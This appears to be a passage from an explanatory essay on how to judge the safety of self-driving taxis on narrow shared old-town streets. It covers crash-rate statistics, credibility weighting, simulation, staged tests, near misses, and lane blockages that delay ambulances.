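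Human drivers do far better than that. German police record about 290,000 injury crashes a year, and vehicles drive a little over 700 billion km a year on German roads, or about 2.5 million km per crash. If each crash involves 1.8 vehicles, as in the United States, an average vehicle is in one about every 1.4 million km. The clean record is therefore consistent with cars 200 times as dangerous as average German traffic. The real rate is surely much lower, but 20,000 km is too little driving to prove it.

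To show it was no worse than the German average, the fleet would need to drive about 4.2 million km on shared streets without an injury. Since these streets make up 2 percent of its driving, it would have to drive 210 million km in total, more than a thousand times what the Zagreb fleet had driven by September. The comparison is also rough, because the German average includes motorways and country roads, and there may be no good figure for human drivers in lanes like the one in the example.

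Insurers often have to judge a risk from a short record. One common method, called credibility weighting, combines that record with a longer one from elsewhere:

estimated rate = *Z* · (rate here) + (1 − *Z*) · (rate elsewhere), with *Z* = *n*/(*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the distance driven on the new streets and *k* is the distance at which both records count equally. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* applies this kind of method to self-driving fleets that move into new conditions. With *n* at 20,000 km and *k* at one million km, *Z* is 2 percent, so 98 percent of the estimate would come from the record on other streets. If the old town is so different that *k* should be only 20,000 km, each record counts for half. An insurer can set a price this way, but nobody can know the right *k* for old towns until cars have driven a long way in several of them.

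### What can replace distance?

Simulation can produce millions of kilometres of driving overnight. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about ordinary traffic. But in a shared street, the result depends on how the simulated people react to the car, which is what researchers understand least.

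Staged tests use a real car and a real street. A team could pull a child-sized dummy out from between parked cars a hundred times, at different speeds and in different weather. A hundred successes would show that the car fails in fewer than about 3 percent of such cases. But testers can only stage situations they think of. They would probably include the child but might not include a man carrying a mattress that hides his legs.

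Near misses and minor crashes are more common than serious crashes, so it takes fewer miles to estimate how often they happen. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board. It includes collisions that, according to simulation, would have happened if the operator had not taken over. The mileage was enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions, but not in severe ones.

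Near misses are harder to define on a narrow street. A common approach is to count moments when a collision is only a second or two away. In the old-town lane, someone stepping out of a house can be in the car's path within a quarter of a second, so almost every front door that opens would count. The engineers would have to find out which of these moments lead to injuries, which requires injury data from the same kind of street.

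A safety case can draw on all this evidence. Waymo says that good results after a launch build confidence in the process it used to approve the software, and so in its next launch. This is the best reason to expect the record to carry over, because it relies on how the company finds dangers rather than on a crash rate from Phoenix. But the company writes the case itself, and its engineers may not know the dangers of an old town. A city could test their understanding by asking them to predict, before service starts, things like how often the cars will brake hard or need help in each lane, and then comparing the predictions with the first months of service.

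### Harm without a crash

Waymo's safety figures don't include a stopped taxi unless something hits it, even if it blocks an old-town lane for half an hour.

Jang's data give some indication of how often self-driving cars get stuck after minor crashes. Reports from all American operators include 791 crashes in which only the self-driving vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was towed. Jang explains that operators recover a car whenever it can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. A broken sensor that would hardly bother a human driver could therefore leave a car blocking a narrow lane until a tow truck arrives.

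A city would learn more from how often taxis block each type of street per thousand trips, how long the blockages last, and how often an ambulance or fire engine has to wait or turn back. Suppose taxis pass through a lane 20 times a day and get stuck on one trip in a thousand, for half an hour each time. They would block the lane for about 3.7 hours a year. If its residents call an ambulance 20 times a year, at random times, a stuck taxi would block an ambulance about once in 120 years. A city with a thousand such lanes would have about eight blocked ambulances a year.

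Blockages are also much easier to measure than injuries. If the taxis made 20 trips a day, five months without getting stuck would be enough to rule out a rate above one blockage per thousand trips.
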